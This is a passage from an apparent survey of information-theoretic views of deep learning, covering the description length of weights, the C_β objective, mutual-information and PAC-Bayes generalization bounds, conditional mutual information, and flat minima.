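An easier question is how precisely one has to know the weights for the network to keep working. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, describe two extremes. If a weight can change without affecting the loss, any constant could replace it, so it contains no information about the dataset. If changing the last binary digit of a weight raises the loss a lot, the weight is very informative and one has to store it precisely.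 The information in the weights is then the length of a code that describes them only as precisely as the task requires.

### Code length at limited precision

The idea goes back to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs it has to learn. They controlled the amount of information by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the noise level during training to balance it against the expected error.

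Bits-back coding turns a noise level into a code length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace it to work by Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp. In this setting, a hypothetical sender and receiver both have the training photos, but only the sender has the labels.

1. Before the sender looks at the labels, the two agree on a distribution P over weights, which defines a code for them.
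2. The sender trains a network and chooses a narrow distribution Q around the trained weights. She then draws weights w at random from Q. To make the random choices, she uses a string of bits that she wants to send anyway.
3. She sends w in the code for P, and then the labels in a code based on the network's predictions. The labels cost L(w) nats, where L(w) = nU(w) is the training loss summed over all n examples.
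4. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats the training, and so obtains Q. From Q and w he can work out which bits the sender used in step 2. He gets those bits for free, so they count as a refund.

The average net message length is the expected loss under Q plus KL(Q ‖ P). For a single weight, let P and Q be bell curves centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. If the sender rounds the weight to the nearest millionth, sending it takes 21.26 bits and the receiver recovers 15.34, which leaves 5.92 bits. Rounding to the nearest billionth adds about 10 bits to both numbers and doesn't change the difference, so the net length stays finite however many digits are sent.

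The 1993 approach was hard to use on most networks. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) gave an easier method for training with this kind of loss and a rule for deleting weights that carry little information.

### The definition of C_β

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, put an adjustable price β on the information. In the notation of the later papers, the complexity of a dataset S is

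C_β(S; P, Q) = E[L(w)] + β KL(Q ‖ P)

where the expectation is over weights w drawn from Q. P is the pre-distribution, which one chooses before seeing the data, and Q is the post-distribution, which one chooses afterwards. The information in the weights at level β is the KL divergence for the Q that minimizes C_β. (In the bottleneck objective of the previous section, β multiplied the other term. There a large β favoured prediction, while here it favours forgetting.)

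In Bayesian statistics, P would be a belief about the weights before seeing the data, and Q would approximate the belief afterwards. Achille and colleagues avoid the names "prior" and "posterior" because their definition doesn't need such beliefs. Any P fixed in advance gives a valid code, though a badly chosen P gives an unnecessarily long one. Q describes how much error one is willing to accept in each weight. After training, the weights are known numbers, so an accurate belief about them would have no width, and its KL divergence from a smooth P would be infinite. Q also need not be the spread of weights from repeating SGD with other random batches, although one may choose that spread. At β = 1, C_β has the same form as the usual loss for training Bayesian networks, so anyone who regards P as a belief can still use the Bayesian interpretation.

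Lowering β reduces the penalty on information, so the best Q becomes narrower and fits the training data better. The lowest expected loss possible for each amount of information forms a curve. The paper on learning tasks calls this curve the structure function of the dataset, after a similar idea by Kolmogorov.

### One weight

Let the pre-distribution be a bell curve with mean 0 and width λ, and the post-distribution a bell curve with width s around the trained weight w*. (λ stood for a curvature in the first section. Here the curvature is h.) Near the minimum, the loss is about L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)², so noise of variance s² raises the expected loss by ½hs². With the standard formula for the KL divergence of two bell curves, this gives

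C_β = L(w*) + ½hs² + (β/2) [s²/λ² + w*²/λ² − 1 + ln(λ²/s²)]

A smaller s reduces the rise in the loss but increases the logarithm. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to s² is zero, which means h + β/λ² = β/s². The best variance is therefore

s² = β/(h + β/λ²)

The table shows the results for λ = 1, β = 0.01 and a trained weight of 0.

| Curvature h | Best width s | Rise in expected loss | Information in the weight |
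|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 nats | 5.9 bits |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.005 nats | 2.6 bits |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.00005 nats | 0.00004 bits |

For the flattest weight, the posterior is almost as wide as the prior, so encoding the weight takes almost no bits. For strongly curved weights, each quadrupling of the curvature halves the posterior's width, which adds one bit.

A trained weight away from zero adds another w*²/(2λ²) nats of information, or 2.9 bits for w* = 2. For a flat weight, moving the centre of Q toward zero avoids most of this. At h = 0.0001, the best centre is about 0.02 instead of 2, since the loss hardly changes in between. The formulas in the papers keep Q centred on the trained weights, so they overstate the information in such weights. They also assume the loss is quadratic over the whole width of Q, which is a much stronger assumption at s = 0.995 than at s = 0.01.

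### Many weights

For k weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian H of the total loss, and the variance becomes a covariance matrix V. The same calculation gives

V = β (H + (β/λ²) I)⁻¹

KL(Q ‖ P) = ½ [‖w*‖²/λ² + tr(V)/λ² − k + k ln λ² − ln det V]

Here I is the identity matrix. Substituting V into C_β makes several terms cancel, and the result is

C_β = L(w*) + (β/2) [‖w*‖²/λ² + ln det(I + λ²H/β)]

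The log-determinant is the sum of ln(1 + λ²hᵢ/β) over all the curvatures hᵢ. The minima of large networks have many directions with zero curvature, and these add nothing to the sum.

*Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, 2018) prints ln det V with a plus sign in the KL divergence. With that sign, the divergence would fall without limit as V shrinks, which would favor infinitely precise weights. The sign is probably a misprint, since the log-determinant in the paper's final result has the correct sign. That paper and *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* also omit the factor ½ in the expansion of the loss, which has the same effect on V as halving β and adds at most half a bit per weight. The first paper gives βH⁻¹ as the best covariance for very large λ, in agreement with the formula above.

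In practice, Achille and colleagues replace H with the Fisher matrix. The difference between the two depends on the network's training errors, so it is small when the network fits its training data well. In a small network that learned to separate points in a plane, the log-determinant of the Fisher matrix grew as the boundary between the classes became more complicated. For a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, they used only the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. The trace was smaller when the network trained on fewer of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, as expected if it measures information.

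However, two sets of weights can have very different traces even if they take about the same number of bits to encode. With λ = 1 and β = 0.01, two weights with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 take 5.3 bits together and have a trace of 10.1. Two weights that both have a curvature of 1 take 5.2 bits together and have a trace of 2. The trace mostly reflects the sharpest directions, while the code length also depends on how many directions are moderately curved.

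### Shannon and Fisher information as special cases

If the dataset is a random draw from a known distribution of datasets, the pre-distribution P that gives the shortest code on average is the average of all the post-distributions. With this choice, the average KL divergence equals I(S;w), Shannon's mutual information between the dataset and the weights. Any other P makes the average code longer by the KL divergence from that average distribution to P.

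Suppose a network has one weight and there are two equally likely datasets. Training gives a weight of −1 on the first dataset and +1 on the second, and the post-distribution has a width of 0.01 in both cases. The best pre-distribution has two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1. With it, the measured information in the weight is 1 bit, enough to identify the dataset. With a bell curve of width 1 as the pre-distribution, the measured information is 6.6 bits. The additional 5.6 bits arise because the bell curve spreads probability over values that training never produces.

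Shannon information gives the tightest version of the PAC-Bayes bound on test error, on average over datasets. But computing it requires the results of training on every possible dataset, and researchers usually have only one.

The Gaussian calculation leads to Fisher information instead. For large λ, the information in the weights is about ½ ln det F plus a term that doesn't depend on the trained weights. One can estimate F from a single trained network. But the additional term grows with ln λ, so the total becomes infinite as the prior becomes completely uninformative. For finite λ, the total is usually far above the Shannon information and is of little use for predicting test error.

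In a third special case, P gives each weight vector a probability that falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that prints it, and Q allows no error. The information in the weights is then their Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. No algorithm can compute this quantity in general.

Achille and colleagues connect the first two measures through the stability of training. The Shannon information depends on how far the final weights move when the dataset changes, relative to the precision that the Fisher matrix requires. If replacing one photo moves a weight by 0.002 and its post-distribution has a width of 0.01, the two post-distributions differ by 0.02 nats, so the weight contains very little information about that photo. They trained a network twice to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the same random seed but replacing one training example. The final weights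 of the two runs were close together compared with the width that the curvature allowed, which suggests that the network hadn't memorized the example. The experiment tested a single replacement on an easy task, and the general formula assumes that the dataset can almost be identified from the weights.

### The price of memorizing random labels

C_β predicts when a network will memorize random labels. With ten classes, memorizing a label lowers the loss by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Nothing else in the data helps predict the label, so the weights need at least 2.30 nats more information to store it, which adds at least 2.30β to C_β. Memorizing therefore lowers C_β when β is below 1 but not when β is above 1, however many labels there are.

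True labels are different because one rule covers many of them. A rule that takes 10,000 nats to store and predicts 50,000 labels lowers the loss by 115,000 nats, so it is worth storing up to β = 11.5. When β is between 1 and 11.5, the best network learns the rule but does not store exceptions such as the mislabelled cat.

Achille and Soatto make the same point by splitting the training loss into four terms. Three of them can only add to the loss: the randomness in the labels, what the weights fail to capture about the true distribution, and how poorly the network uses what they capture. The fourth, which is subtracted, is the information that the weights contain about the training labels beyond what the true distribution explains. Ordinary training can reduce the loss by increasing this term, and a penalty on the information in the weights counteracts that.

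To test the prediction, they trained a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels and minimized a version of C_β. They multiplied each weight by random noise whose strength the network could learn, and used a log-uniform pre-distribution, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. They used large batches of 500 to reduce the noise from SGD itself. Near β = 1, the network switched sharply from fitting the random labels to not fitting them, for datasets of various sizes. In a second experiment with 10,000 random labels, three architectures all switched at a β slightly below 1. With true labels, the network fitted the data without memorizing them over a wide range of β above 1.

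They also measured how much information the weights contained as they randomized more of the labels. Fully random labels took about 3 nats per example, somewhat more than the 2.30 needed to memorize them. The excess is plausible because the log-uniform code gives only an upper limit on the Shannon information. At 3 nats per label, memorizing would stop lowering the training objective at β = 0.77, which may explain why the switch came early (though the 3 nats come from a run at β = 0.1).

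In their 2019 paper on learning tasks, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Gaussian code. They first trained a convolutional network in the ordinary way, then minimized C_β for five more epochs. With random labels, the switch did not occur at β = 1, which they attribute to the different code, but it occurred at a similar β for 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 labels. Networks trained on true labels switched at higher values, and the value was much higher for the simple MNIST digits than for CIFAR-100, which has photos in a hundred classes.

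The exact threshold therefore depends on the code, but it did not depend on the number of labels under either code. Both experiments explicitly added a penalty on the information in the weights to the loss. Ordinary SGD has no such penalty, so these results don't show that it limits this information by itself.

### From weights to activations

Achille and Soatto also argue that a network with little information in its weights must ignore irrelevant details in new inputs. In general, the information in the weights is independent of the information in the activations, so their three-step argument needs additional assumptions.

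The first concerns a nuisance N, a feature of the input X that is unrelated to the label Y. Suppose the activations Z are sufficient, meaning that they keep everything the input reveals about the label. Then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

This holds because the activations can't contain more information about the label and the nuisance together than about the input, and the label already accounts for I(X;Y) of that information. In the example of a cat or dog on a sofa or lawn, I(X;Y) is 1 bit, so activations with 2 bits of information about the photo have 1 bit left for the background, and activations with 1 bit have none left.

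The second step uses noise in the weights to limit I(X;Z). If a layer computes Z = WX and each weight in W is noisy, the activations are noisy too. Let α be the variance of the logarithm of the noise factor. A weight then contains −½ ln α nats, up to an arbitrary constant, and the information per activation is at most

−½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) + c, with c no larger than 1 nat

For small α, the first term is almost equal to −½ ln α. At α = 0.01, a weight contains 2.303 nats and the first term is 2.305 nats. So, apart from the constants, an activation can hold roughly as much information about the new input as a single weight holds about the old data. The derivation assumes that the inputs to the layer are uncorrelated and not too heavy-tailed, that the activations are roughly Gaussian, and that all weights in the layer have the same α.

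Third, by the data processing inequality, the limit for the whole network is the smallest of the limits for its layers.

Multiplying the weights by noise also avoids a problem from the bottleneck dispute. Saxe and colleagues' linear network multiplies its input by *a* and later divides by *a*. The amount of information depended on *a* when the noise had a fixed size, but it does not when the noise is proportional to the weight.

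#### Ordinary networks

A trained network has no noise in its weights, so Achille and colleagues define effective information as the information about the input that would survive in the activations if noise were added to the weights. The noise is as large as the best post-distribution allows. To first order, it gives the activations a covariance of JVJᵀ, where V is the covariance of the weight noise and J contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights.

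Consider a neuron that computes z = wx with w = 1. If its post-distribution has a width of 0.01, an input of 10 gives 10 ± 0.1 and an input of 11 gives 11 ± 0.11, so the outputs are easy to tell apart. If the width is 1, the outputs are 10 ± 10 and 11 ± 11, and the neuron is nearly useless for distinguishing the two. A small Fisher matrix means wide post-distributions and therefore little effective information. (The paper's formula has JFJᵀ where its proof gives (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹, but the effect goes in the same direction.)

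But the noise is hypothetical. The real network computes exactly 10 and 11, and its next layer can use the difference. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may retain details irrelevant to the task, but maintain that the classifier can't access them. Effective information is better understood as a measure of which details the network relies on. It doesn't limit what someone else could extract, and the probes in Fedzechkina and colleagues' study recovered a good deal of information from the final outputs.

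#### Tests and limits

Achille and Soatto tested the argument on MNIST digits partly covered by ten small squares in random positions. They trained classifiers with different values of β, then trained a second network to judge whether a pattern of squares matched a set of activations. They used its answers to estimate I(Z;N), though the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate. The estimate fell as the information in the weights fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. In another experiment, they trained networks to recognize 40 attributes of faces and reconstructed the pictures from the activations. With a higher β, the reconstructions kept the facial features, but the backgrounds and hairstyles were more random.

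These networks had noisy weights and an explicit penalty on information, so the experiments match the theory's assumptions but not ordinary training. The numerical limit is also loose. For a layer with 192 outputs, as in the small AlexNet, and α = 0.01, it allows up to 635 nats about each input, while a choice between cat and dog takes 0.69 nats. Sufficiency on new inputs is a further assumption, and it can fail if those inputs differ too much from the training data.

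More fundamentally, low information in the weights forces invariance only under some codes. Suppose the first layer of a network keeps its initial random weights, generated from a seed that the sender and receiver both know, and only the later layers train. Sending the first layer requires no bits, and its weights contain no information about the dataset, yet its activations can preserve the whole input. The argument doesn't cover this case because under its log-uniform code, a weight takes few bits to send only if it is noisy. Invariance comes from the low precision of the weights, and low information implies low precision only under suitable codes.

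### How much depends on the code?

Different codes can need very different numbers of bits to describe the same weights. Changing λ from 1 to 10 adds 3.3 bits for every strongly curved weight. If all the weights in the small Inception network from the random-label study were strongly curved, the total would rise by 5.5 million bits without changing what the network does.

Changing the code can reverse the order of two measurements, unlike changing the unit, to which Achille and colleagues compare it. For example, one solution might have a weight at 0 and a curvature of 100, and another a weight at 4 and a curvature of 1, again with λ = 1 and β = 0.01. If the pre-distribution is centred on 0, the first takes 5.9 bits and the second 14.2. If it is centred on 4, the first takes 17.5 bits and the second 2.6.

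They also report a toy model that shows how inefficient a code can be. The model had to estimate the mean of 100 numbers and used a formula with many equivalent solutions. Its weights contained about 4 nats of Shannon information, but encoding them with the best Gaussian pre-distribution took between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. The larger figure is hard to explain if the model has a single weight, as the description suggests, because the best λ would then have to exceed the typical width of the post-distribution by a factor of about e⁴⁰⁰⁰. The Gaussian code certainly takes more nats, though, since Shannon information is the minimum by definition.

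P must be chosen before training. Otherwise one could set it equal to Q, and every network would have a code length of zero. When P is fixed beforehand, the code length averaged over datasets cannot be less than the Shannon information. Differences in code length under the same P are also more informative than totals. For example, the log-uniform pre-distribution determines the total only up to a constant, which cancels when one compares the same network trained on true and on random labels.

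The total information in the weights matters because Hinton and van Camp's original condition was that the weights should contain much less information than the training outputs. If 4% of the small Inception network's weights contained 2.6 bits each, their total would exceed the 166,000 bits that the CIFAR-10 labels can contain. Achille and colleagues concede that the code for a typical network's weights is far longer than the code for its labels. They rely instead on how the information in the weights changes with β.

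## Does storing less about the data mean generalizing better?

Later theorems support Hinton and van Camp's idea. If I(S;w) is small compared with the number of training examples, the generalization gap (the error on new data minus the training error) must be small on average. But a method can store a great deal about its examples and still generalize, and for some problems every accurate method has to.

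### The mutual information bound

Building on work by Russo and Zou, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;w)/n)

The average is over random training sets of n independent examples and over the randomness of training. The number σ describes how much the loss varies between examples. For any fixed weights, the loss must fluctuate no more wildly than a bell curve of width σ. (It is unrelated to the gradient variance σ² in the noise level D.) Any loss between a and b meets this condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so σ is ½ if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. For 50,000 training examples, the bound then gives:

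| Information in the weights | Limit on the average gap |
|---|---|
| 5,000 nats | 0.22 |
| 100,000 nats | 1 |
| 115,000 nats (50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels) | 1.07 |
| 1 million nats | 3.2 |
| 36.6 million nats (small Inception network at 32 bits per weight) | 19 |

An error rate can't rise by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless, or "vacuous". The bound is more informative when we use a measured gap between training and test error to calculate the minimum information in the weights. The small Inception network had a gap of 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones. If those runs were typical, its weights contained at least 81,000 nats about the training set with random labels and at least 2,000 with true labels.

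A network can have a small gap between training and test error even when both errors are high. A network whose parameters don't depend on the training data stores no information about it and has no gap, but it gets 90% of CIFAR-10 images wrong.

The proof compares the weights paired with the dataset that produced them and the same weights paired with a fresh dataset that had no influence on them. I(S;w) is the KL divergence between the distributions of these two pairs.

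1. With a fresh dataset, the gap is zero on average. It fluctuates by about σ/√n, because the error on a dataset is an average of n independent losses.
2. A general inequality for KL divergences, due to Donsker and Varadhan, gives I(S;w) ≥ λ E[gap] − ln E′[exp(λ gap)] for every number λ. E is the average with the original dataset and E′ the average with a fresh one.
3. The condition on the loss limits the last term to λ²σ²/(2n).
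4. The best choice of λ is n E[gap]/σ². It gives I(S;w) ≥ n E[gap]²/(2σ²), which rearranges to the bound.

### PAC-Bayes, a bound for one dataset

Nobody can calculate I(S;w) from a single dataset. The PAC-Bayes bound, which goes back to McAllester in 1999, avoids this problem. One fixes a pre-distribution P before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every post-distribution Q then satisfies

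E[error on new data] ≤ E[training error] + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

for losses between 0 and 1, where the averages are over weights drawn from Q. Everything on the right-hand side is computable from one dataset and one trained network. With 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.2238. The mutual information bound gives 0.2236 for the same number of nats, so the 95% confidence costs almost nothing.

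The actual code length depends on P, which is rarely the best possible code. The guarantee also applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, not to the exact weights that training found.

C_β weighs the same KL divergence against the training loss, so minimizing it limits the gap. A result that Xu and Raginsky cite implies a limit of 1/(2β) on the average gap if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and Q is the exact minimizer. At β = 5 the limit is 0.1 regardless of how many weights the network has, though the training error may be high at that β.

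### Adding up information over noisy steps

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, found a way to limit I(S;w) for training methods that add Gaussian noise to every step. The best-known example is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with such noise. Let the noise in step t have width sₜ in each of the k weights, and let no gradient be longer than G. The argument then goes as follows:

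1. The final weights can't contain more information about the data than the whole path of weights from the first step to the last.
2. The information in the path is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it.
3. Once the previous weights are known, the new ones depend on the data only through the current batch. A step therefore adds only what a noisy copy of the gradient reveals about that batch.
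4. A signal of length ηₜG, spread over k weights with noise of width sₜ, can transmit at most (k/2) ln(1 + ηₜ²G²/(k sₜ²)) nats. This is never more than ηₜ²G²/(2sₜ²).

Adding up the steps and inserting the total into Xu and Raginsky's bound gives

|average gap| ≤ √((σ²/n) Σₜ ηₜ²G²/sₜ²)

With a learning rate of 0.05, gradients no longer than 1, and noise of width 0.05, each step adds at most half a nat of information about the data. Over 10,000 steps that is at most 5,000 nats, so for 50,000 examples the limit on the generalization gap is again 0.22.

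The number of weights no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects how far the noise moves the weights in total. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights. Noise of width 0.05 in each of them moves the weights by a total distance of about 64 per step, while the gradient moves them by at most 0.05, so training would hardly work. If the noise is only as long as the gradient step, the formula in step 4 allows 570,000 nats per step, and the bound is vacuous after one step.

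These figures use a worst-case bound on the gradients, G. Later studies replaced G with quantities measured during training, which are often orders of magnitude smaller. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, report that this approach has produced non-vacuous bounds for SGLD on modern networks and datasets.

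### SGD without added noise

Ordinary SGD has sₜ = 0, which makes the bound infinite. The random choice of batches doesn't make it finite, because the proof counts everything the weights reveal about the batches.

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved this by adding noise only in the analysis. SGD runs as usual and ends at the weights w. On paper, one adds a little Gaussian noise after every step but keeps the gradients that SGD actually computed, so the noisy path ends near w. The information in the noisy weights is finite, and a second term accounts for the difference between them and the real ones:

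|average gap| ≤ √((4σ²/n) Σₜ (ηₜ²/sₜ²) E[Γₜ + Vₜ]) + |E[Δ_new − Δ_train]|

Vₜ is the average squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient over the whole data distribution. Γₜ measures how much the gradient over the whole distribution changes when the accumulated noise shifts the weights. Adding this noise to the final weights changes the loss by Δ_new on new data and by Δ_train on the training set.

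Suppose the total noise has a variance of 0.0001 in each weight, and the curvatures add up to 1,000 for the training loss and 1,200 for the loss on new data. The noise raises the training loss by 0.05 and the loss on new data by 0.06, so the last term is 0.01. Stronger noise would reduce the square root but increase this term. The bound is valid for every noise schedule fixed in advance, so one can look for the schedule that best balances the two terms without changing how SGD runs.

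Neu and colleagues' noise schedule can't depend on the path SGD takes. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) relaxes this restriction, but its bound has an extra term when the noise differs from a reference version.

The bound has serious gaps as an explanation of SGD. It improves with larger batches, which often give worse results in practice. For one pass over the data in small batches, Neu and colleagues could only make the bound shrink as n^(−1/3), with a learning rate that falls as 1/n. For convex losses, older methods give n^(−1/2) with much larger learning rates. Neu and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalize. According to *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), existing information bounds make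 too little use of flatness and fail to track the true generalization gap when flatness varies.

### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information can be infinite even for a method that generalizes. For example, a classifier might have a single weight, a cutoff, and label every number above it "dog". Training can simply set the cutoff to the smallest training example labelled "dog". If the numbers vary continuously, the cutoff stores that example to infinitely many digits, so I(S;w) is infinite, even though storing one example out of thousands does little harm to generalization.

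Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, measure how well one could recognize the training examples rather than reconstruct them. They draw 2n examples, arrange them in n pairs, and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other example, the "ghost", is not used in training. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much information the trained weights give about the coin flips to someone who already has all 2n examples.

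There are only n coins, so CMI can't exceed n bits. If a method gives away k of its examples and nothing about the others, its CMI is k bits, even if each example has infinitely many digits. For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

|average gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n)

with CMI in nats. A network that gives away 1,000 of its 50,000 photos has a CMI of 693 nats, which limits the gap to 0.17. If it also fits its training set perfectly, a second bound limits the average error on new data to 3 CMI/n, or about 0.04. A network that gives away all its photos gets a vacuous limit of 1.18.

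Haghifam and colleagues report that CMI yields the best possible error rates for classes of limited VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is), provided that some classifier in the class makes no errors. Plain mutual information does not yield these rates.

### Learning that requires memorization

The strongest negative results come from stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is a convex function of the weights with a limited slope, and the weights stay within a ball of fixed size. With n training examples, suitably tuned gradient descent reaches an error within about 1/√n of the best possible, regardless of the number of weights.

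Haghifam and colleagues constructed a family of such problems in which the information bounds never shrink. Their theorem is for large n, but n = 10 examples illustrate the construction, which then has 153,600 weights and 200 steps of gradient descent. Each example is a list of 153,600 random bits, one per weight, and in about 150 positions all ten examples have a zero. The loss makes gradient descent move the weights in those positions by one full step and leave the others closer to zero, so anyone can find the positions from the final weights. A ghost example almost certainly has a 1 in at least one of them, which makes it easy to distinguish from a training example. CMI therefore grows in proportion to n, its largest possible rate, and the bound stays constant while the true gap shrinks as 1/√n.

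Adding noise to the weights in the analysis doesn't fix the bound. If the noise is spread equally over so many weights and is strong enough to hide the positions, it changes the loss by an amount that doesn't shrink with n. PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problems. Haghifam and colleagues think this casts doubt on using such noise to study deep networks too.

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that no training method avoids the problem for plain mutual information. It uses a simple example in which each data point z is a list of k numbers, all ±1/√k, and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖², so the task is to estimate an average. For a given number of examples n and a given accuracy, the information in the weights must grow in proportion to k. For methods with the usual error of about 1/√n, the mutual information bound is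 at least of order √k/n^2.25. Ignoring constants, this bound is vacuous for 100 examples and more than a billion weights, whereas a classical argument limits the generalization gap to about 1/√n, or 0.1, for any number of weights.

This doesn't contradict the bounds for noisy training. Livni explains that keeping the information low would require noise that grows with the number of weights, which would make the training error large. The same problem arose in the Inception example.

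Livni's result doesn't show how many examples a method has to store, since a single example already contains about k bits. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) used CMI to answer this in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They constructed a convex problem in which every method that gets within ε of the best possible loss has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some data distribution. About 1/ε² examples are enough to learn the problem, so a method that uses no more than that must memorize a constant fraction of them. At ε = 0.01, the CMI bound and the number of examples needed are both of order 10,000.

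This result defines memorization through an adversary that sees the trained weights and one example, and has to decide whether the example was in the training set. Attias and colleagues describe an adversary that identifies a constant fraction of the training examples with high confidence and rarely mistakes new examples for training examples.

So a method can generalize well while storing a lot about its data, and information bounds of this kind can't explain the success of gradient descent in general. Low information still guarantees a small gap between training and test error. The counterexamples are also worst cases, with specially constructed data and often far more weights than examples. Learning from photographs may require storing much less. The counterexamples also don't show that memorizing more improves a network, only that accurate methods also memorize in these problems.

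One possible solution is to measure the information only after simplifying the weights, as *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) does with random projections and rounding. This is a natural approach to Livni's problem, where the gap depends on inner products between long vectors. A random projection to 400 dimensions preserves these inner products to within about 0.05, and the projected weights need far fewer bits.

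### Non-vacuous bounds for real networks

For a long time, all bounds for realistic networks were vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the first exceptions to Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 searched for the Q that minimizes the PAC-Bayes bound for a three-layer network on MNIST. Later bounds covered convolutional networks with up to 20 layers on CIFAR-10. Most of these results apply only to networks with random weights.

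In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous bound for language models by compressing LLaMA2 to 2 bits per weight. A compressed model's short code keeps the bound small, but the bound may not hold for the original model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a surrogate model to address this kind of problem. In the simplest case, if a compressed classifier has an error of at most 20% and gives a different answer from the original on at most 3% of inputs, the original's error is at most 23%.

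*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with a measure based on a dictionary of features. The losses below are in bits per token, and the baseline is the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

| Model | Calibration samples | Measured loss | Bound | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 (vacuous) | 15.62 |
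| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Even the successful bounds are weak. With 200,000 samples, GPT-2's bound guarantees that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.7 times the probability of a uniform guess, while its measured loss corresponds to about 300 times. For Gemma the figures are roughly 21 and 3,000. The paper presents Gemma's better bound as a sign that larger models are more efficient in this respect, but the models' dictionaries also differ in size, with 16,384 features for Gemma and 24,576 for GPT-2.

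Fine-tuning and prompting are more promising because the original model is fixed before the new data arrive and doesn't add to the code length. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about models trained on answers that a program can check. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives PAC-Bayes bounds for choosing the best prompt. For a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a code that treats all prompts alike needs 216 nats. The resulting bound limits the gap to 0.33 with 1,000 examples but is vacuous with 100. If P instead favours plausible prompts, and the chosen one takes only 4 bits per token, the limit with 100 examples falls to 0.55.

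A test set is far better than any of these bounds for measuring how well a network performs. Ten thousand held-out images determine the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the weights contain. The bounds are useful mainly for testing explanations of generalization. For that purpose, a bound should be non-vacuous and should also rise and fall with the true generalization gap when the training method changes.

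## Flat minima and the volume of good solutions

The flatness of the minimum that training reaches is a natural candidate for a quantity that varies with the generalization gap. A minimum is flat if one can change the weights by some distance without raising the loss much, and sharp if even small changes raise it a lot. Many researchers have suggested that flat minima generalize better. Whether this is true depends on how one measures flatness, and the common measures give conflicting results even for networks with two weights.

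### The coding argument

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays about the same. Much like Hinton and van Camp, they argue that a large region takes fewer bits to describe because any point in it will do, and that networks with short descriptions overfit less.

To measure the region, they fit a box inside it. Each weight can move by up to Δᵢ in either direction, and the box must be small enough that the network's outputs on the training inputs hardly change. To describe a weight, the sender starts with an interval covering all permitted values. She halves it repeatedly, writing down one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the interval lies inside the box. If the permitted values run from −8 to 8, a tolerance of ±0.5 takes at most 5 bits and a tolerance of ±0.0005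 at most 15. Apart from a constant, the total number of bits is minus the logarithm of the box's volume.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say that their method, unlike Hinton and van Camp's, doesn't depend on a good prior for the weights. But halving a fixed interval is equivalent to using a uniform prior, so the choice of code still matters.

Their training algorithm adds to the error a penalty for small boxes. In one experiment, networks with 20 hidden neurons learned to classify 200 noisy points in a plane. Because of the noise, no classifier can have an error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks trained without the penalty had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this minimum, and ten trained with it were at most 0.25 points above. The penalty had switched off 19 of the 20 hidden neurons, as well as the one of the two inputs that was irrelevant.

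### Four measures of flatness

Most later researchers look at the loss instead of the outputs and use the Hessian H. The usual measures are:

- **The largest eigenvalue**, or curvature in the sharpest direction.
- **The trace**, or sum of the curvatures. It determines how much equal random noise in all the weights raises the loss on average.
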